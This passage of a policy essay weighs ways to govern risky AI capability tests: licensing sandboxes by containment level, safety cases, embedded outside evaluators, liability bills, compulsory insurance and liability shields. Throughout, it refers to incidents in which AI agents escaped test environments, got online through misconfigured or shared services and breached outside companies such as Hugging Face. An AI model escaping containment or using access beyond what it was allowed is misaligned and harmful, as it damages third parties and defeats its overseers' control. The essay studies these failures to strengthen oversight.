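A company also needs to know whose agent is on its network. A bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler would give NIST a year from enactment to write standards for identifying agents. According to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), the standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them.

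Mandatory reporting, like liability, gives operators a reason not to search their old runs for incidents. US aviation has partly addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report safety concerns to NASA instead of to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. If a pilot reports an inadvertent violation within ten days, the regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for accidents or crimes. A similar rule could waive fines for evaluators that promptly report near-misses, but it should not excuse them from telling a victim or paying for the damage.

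### Licensing laboratories by containment level

Several schemes would have outsiders vet AI companies. Senator Mark Warner's bill would direct the FTC to create independent bodies to vet companies that sell AI agents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI's disclosure. It would instead require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). That requirement would have changed little at OpenAI, where staff already had the power to stop the run in June.

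A stricter scheme would license the test environment, as governments do with laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In the United States, an advisory government manual defines four biosafety levels. Level 1 is for organisms that rarely make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for often fatal ones, such as Ebola, that require sealed suits or cabinets and a dedicated air supply. A separate federal programme requires laboratories to register before they keep certain pathogens, submit to inspections, and immediately report any release outside the primary containment barriers, even if nobody falls ill. The agencies' Key Practices for AI testing are roughly comparable to the manual, but AI testing has no equivalent of the registration programme.

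An AI version could look like this. The levels are an illustration, and no authority has adopted them.

| Level | What the model can probably do | Minimum containment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little useful hacking | An ordinary container with logs |
| 2 | Exploit known flaws | A virtual machine, a connection test before each run, and a check of everything on each allowlisted site |
| 3 | Find new flaws | No internet, no services shared with other systems, and a live monitor that can halt the run |
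| 4 | Break through well-defended networks | Physically separate machines and an outside inspection |

Level 3 would have ruled out OpenAI's shared package store, and the connection test at level 2 should have caught Irregular's mistake. The allowlist check would have caught Frontier's mistake, but Frontier might not have needed a licence. A licensing rule would be hard to enforce for open-weight models. AISI would have needed an exemption to run its July test at level 3, so somebody outside the project would have had to approve the internet access.

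Biology laboratories handle unidentified samples cautiously until they know more. This practice suggests a response to the objection that biologists usually know which organism they are handling, whereas a dangerous-capability evaluation is meant to find out what the model can do. An evaluator could assume that a new model is at least as capable as its predecessor and move it to a lower level only after testing. Any successor to GPT-6 Astra, which broke through AISI's hardest network, would then start at level 4.

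Licensed laboratories have also failed. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in southern England that a public research institute shared with Merial, a private vaccine maker. Investigators concluded the virus had probably leaked from old drains. The two organisations and the government had known the drains needed work but had not agreed who would pay. This closely resembles the gap between Anthropic and Irregular, since each organisation had expertise but neither took charge of the connection. A licence should therefore name one person responsible for each shared service. A licence would not guarantee compensation either. In 2009 the High Court rejected claims for lost income from farmers whose animals had not caught the disease, because their losses were purely financial.

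Another open question is who would write the standard. OpenAI has urged Congress to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, but Senator Josh Hawley does not want AI companies to help write the rules. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that developers could end up paying their own evaluators under Anthropic's draft. Developers know a great deal about how their sandboxes fail, so excluding them entirely would be a mistake. They could contribute to the technical standard while a separate body grants the licences and charges a fixed fee regardless of the result.

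### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used them. On 28 September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

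The proposed guidelines would cover much of what went wrong at OpenAI. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers would use versions of the model still in training to attack their own sandboxes and every service the model could reach. They would keep transcripts in storage that nobody can edit later. A live monitor would alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it led to harm. If OpenAI had followed these guidelines in May, it would have had to test the package store, and the June run would probably have stopped without waiting for staff to interpret the alert.

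The guidelines formally cover only training, so they would not require a safety case for an evaluation. An older proposal, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), has a similar gap. It calls for safety cases before developers develop or deploy a system, but its definition of development lists designing, training, fine-tuning and applying safeguards, not testing. In practice, OpenAI has extended many of the protections beyond training. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, also covers evaluation, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. But a model can go through many hacking tests during the research stage, so a review at the end of that stage would come too late for some of them.

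A safety case for a single batch of tests could be short. For Irregular's malicious-employee scenario, the main claim would be that the model cannot harm anyone outside the test. Three further claims would support it:

1. The machines have no route to the internet. The evidence is a record of failed connection attempts made that day.
2. If a route appears anyway, a monitor stops the run before the model can attack anyone. The evidence is a recent drill.
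3. The company names and addresses in the instructions belong to nobody real. The evidence is a fresh search.

Irregular could not have produced the first piece of evidence. At AISI, the first claim would have been false by design, and the case would have depended on a monitor that did not exist. Frontier's case would also have needed a claim about the integrity of the test.

Safety cases can become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An evaluator could easily assume the same of a sandbox after thousands of uneventful runs. The remedy is to require new tests and have someone outside the project try to refute the safety case.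 OpenAI's reviews are largely internal. It says its safety advisory group may review decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board.

OpenAI has published some evidence of its own. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. A real escape in September is more persuasive, because OpenAI knew what it was looking for in the replay. In that case, a model in training got online through a misconfigured service that looks up internet addresses. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

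On 1 December OpenAI went further and proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, says that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. Good monitoring would help contain a test, but a model could pass this check and still run on a network that someone had connected by mistake.

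### Evaluators inside the developer

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in its operations, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic works with METR, while OpenAI has agreements with METR and three other organisations.

Whether this includes test infrastructure depends on what each developer lets the evaluators see. OpenAI's agreements cover source code and monitoring systems, which should let an evaluator examine much of the harness and the alerts it produces, but not necessarily probe the network. Anthropic has committed to giving access to its operations, which could include its own sandboxes but would not ordinarily include Irregular's. An explicit right to inspect contractors' environments would remove this uncertainty.

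Some OpenAI staff noticed the agents' misuse of the package store in May. An embedded evaluator, whose job did not depend on finishing the run, might have pressed harder to halt it. The evaluator would have missed Irregular's open connection unless they also had access to the contractor's testing. They would also have missed the failures at AISI and Frontier, since neither was testing inside a developer.

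Preparing for outside scrutiny can itself uncover incidents, as when Anthropic discovered its fourth while assembling transcripts for METR. But Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a fair point in its title. METR and Redwood had considerable access when they reviewed the Hugging Face breach, but only for the week that OpenAI chose. Evaluators need the freedom to choose what they investigate and to publish what they find.

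Developers reasonably worry that evaluators could leak their secrets or create new security holes. They could limit both risks by letting evaluators work on company machines and by removing confidential details, but not conclusions, from reports. A bigger weakness is that a developer can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI, which could give evaluators authority that does not depend on the developer's permission.

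### The Senate's liability bills

The White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way of keeping AI safe, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, who adds that experts doubt whether US law covers rogue agents. Hawley, a Republican, and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October to address that gap. The bill would apply parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to two groups, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

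- **Operators** would be liable if they knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- **Developers** would face civil and criminal liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards against it.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop violations.

This would be a substantial change, because victims suing under the Act currently must prove intentional access. If the bill lets them sue on the new grounds, a company like Hugging Face could recover the cost of investigating an intrusion by proving recklessness or missing safeguards.

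The bill's effect on evaluators depends largely on whether "safeguards" includes containment or only safeguards built into the model. A developer that commissions a hacking test always has reason to know that the model might be able to hack, and it deliberately switches off the classifiers. If only built-in safeguards count, every such test could be evidence against the developer. If containment counts, the bill would in effect require a secure sandbox, and a developer could defend itself by showing that it had checked the network. The final text should say that containment counts.

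MeriTalk's summary of the operator's test also oddly applies the word "recklessly" to the agent. The Ninth Circuit treated an agent as a tool in the Perplexity case, and a tool cannot be reckless. Hawley's own earlier description, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, makes more sense because he proposes liability for companies that design agents recklessly and for users who deploy them recklessly.

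OpenAI would be the clearest target among the 2026 cases, since it was both operator and developer and had received warnings. Irregular was probably careless rather than reckless, so the greater risk in its case might fall on Anthropic as the developer. AISI could still argue that it was immune as part of a foreign government, and Frontier's model did not hack anyone.

*Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a congressional panel on 13 October warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent broke the law. This is a serious problem for the bill's test of developer liability, which resembles ordinary negligence but could carry criminal penalties. Murphy has said the bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time". Congress could keep the negligence-like standard for compensation but require recklessness for a criminal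 conviction.

Other opponents worry about competition with China. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion column, argues that liability would discourage AI development and compares it to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers drove its car. The comparison fits criminals who misuse a released model, but not a failed test, where no criminal is involved and the company that built the model is usually also the one running it.

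Two other bills could help outsiders. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). The bill text on congress.wiki has sections on developers' and deployers' liability for harm to a "business or consumer", so companies might be able to claim, which they can't do under the EU's product liability directive. A court would still have to decide whether an unreleased model counts as a product.

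The AI LEAD Act also has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations", which could matter to small evaluators. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major AI provider's commercial terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. An evaluator testing a released model under terms like these could bear the whole loss.

None of the bills seems likely to pass soon. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House, and the September hearing ended without agreement on what to do next.

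### Compulsory insurance

A right to sue is of little use if the evaluator cannot pay damages. The October panel discussed compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the 1957 US law on compensation for nuclear accidents. Under that law, operators of large reactors buy $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, reactor owners each contribute up to about $158 million per reactor to a common fund. The cover also protects others who might be liable, such as contractors, so victims do not have to work out which company was at fault before they can be paid. This would have helped the companies that models attacked from Irregular's network.

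The panellists raised two objections. Insurers would struggle to price a technology that changes so quickly, and different companies' systems may share the same weakness. A simple example shows why the second is so awkward for a common fund. Suppose six developers each carry $5 million of insurance and split any larger loss equally. If one of them causes a $100 million loss, the insurer pays $5 million and each developer pays

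($100 million − $5 million) ÷ 6 ≈ $15.8 million

A $15.8 million share is far more manageable for one company than $95 million. But if all six developers use the same flawed package store and each causes a $100 million loss, each pays $15.8 million six times, or $95 million in total, so the fund has not spread the losses. It would still help victims if one developer went bankrupt, as long as the others could pay.

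Compulsory insurance would not directly have prevented any of the four kinds of failure, but it could have done so indirectly if insurers had required a connection test or a review of shared services. Regulators could start with a low compulsory minimum, collect the claims data insurers need, and leave catastrophic losses to a common fund. But Price-Anderson also caps the nuclear industry's total liability, and a similar cap in AI law would leave others to bear any losses above it.

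### The case for a liability shield

By contrast, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since advised the White House and now works at OpenAI, proposed limiting developers' liability in 2025. According to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, an essay on his paper, the government would license private bodies to set safety standards. Developers who chose to be certified and audited once a year would be protected from tort claims when customers misused their models. They would lose that protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

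Ball compares developers to utilities. People don't sue the phone company when a fraudster uses a telephone, but an electricity company can be liable if it neglects its power lines and they start a fire. A failed sandbox is much more like the neglected power line, and Ball agrees that OpenAI "could and likely should face tort liability" if one of its models escaped from a test and began defrauding people. His proposed liability shield also would not cover harm from a developer's own internal use of a model.

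The proposed shield would therefore leave OpenAI exposed to liability over Hugging Face. The Irregular cases are less certain, because the models did not escape and the network belonged to someone else. A developer might argue that Irregular was a customer that misused its model. That argument would be strained, since Anthropic commissioned the test and wrote the prompt, but a statute could rule it out by excluding all pre-release testing from the shield. The proposal shields only developers, so it does not protect AISI or Frontier.

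Certification might still improve sandboxes if the private standards covered them, but standard-setters might compete for customers by being lenient. The essay suggests making them put up money that they would lose if their standards proved inadequate, and requiring developers to carry insurance. Ball's answer is that the government could revoke a careless body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose protection. That penalty may be too severe for a regulator to impose on a body that certifies several of the largest companies.

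### Would heavier duties discourage testing?

A developer that must pay for failed tests has a reason to run fewer of them. Running fewer tests would also give it less knowledge that a claimant could use against it, particularly under a bill that bases liability on what the developer had "reason to know". The public could then face more dangerous models with less warning. This objection deserves more weight than the general complaint that liability slows AI development, because the tests exist to protect the public.

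Suppose a batch of 3,000 runs costs the developer $80,000 and is worth $100,000 to it. In the earlier illustration, the expected loss to outsiders from a batch of that size was about $128,000. The developer would run the tests if it didn't have to pay for that loss, but would cancel them if it did, because its total cost would rise to about $208,000. If the results would also have been worth $200,000 to the public, cancelling would leave society worse off, because the total benefit of $300,000 exceeds the total cost.

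Now add a $500 connection test that prevents 90% of the expected loss. The total cost falls to

$80,000 + $500 + $12,800 = $93,300

and the developer runs the tests again. So liability need not deter testing where cheap precautions work, as at Irregular. It is a bigger problem where the remaining risk is expensive to remove, as with the unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store, or where taking the model offline would spoil the test. In those cases a government that wants the results could help pay for the test or insure it. Letting the evaluator off would make the hacked company pay instead.

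Lawmakers can also make it harder for developers to avoid liability by skipping tests. The EU already requires evaluations of the most capable models, and Anthropic's draft bill would require testing in the United States. Even without such a requirement, a developer that released an untested model would struggle to argue that it had acted reasonably.

The concern about driving tests in-house is harder to answer. If only outside evaluators needed licences and insurance, developers would have a reason to run the tests themselves, and the public would lose an independent view. Safety might not improve either, since the year's most serious breach came from OpenAI's own network. The same containment rules should therefore apply to anyone who runs a high-risk test, including developers and public institutes. That would remove the legal advantage of testing in-house but not the financial one, because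 OpenAI can afford a licence much more easily than a company with 50 employees can, let alone a nonprofit.

Small evaluators could share licensed facilities, much as biologists who need a biosafety level 4 laboratory travel to one of the few that exist. Sharing would keep more evaluators in business, but one mistake at a facility could affect everyone who uses it, so each facility would need its own inspections and a duty to warn its users.

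Nobody has measured how much legal duties deter dangerous-capability evaluations. Failures can stop tests without any new law, as happened in the summer when AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all paused some of their work after their incidents. Before the heavier duties begin, a regulator could require developers to report how many high-risk evaluations they run and how many they give to outsiders. If the numbers fell sharply once the duties began, the regulator would have grounds to adjust the rules.
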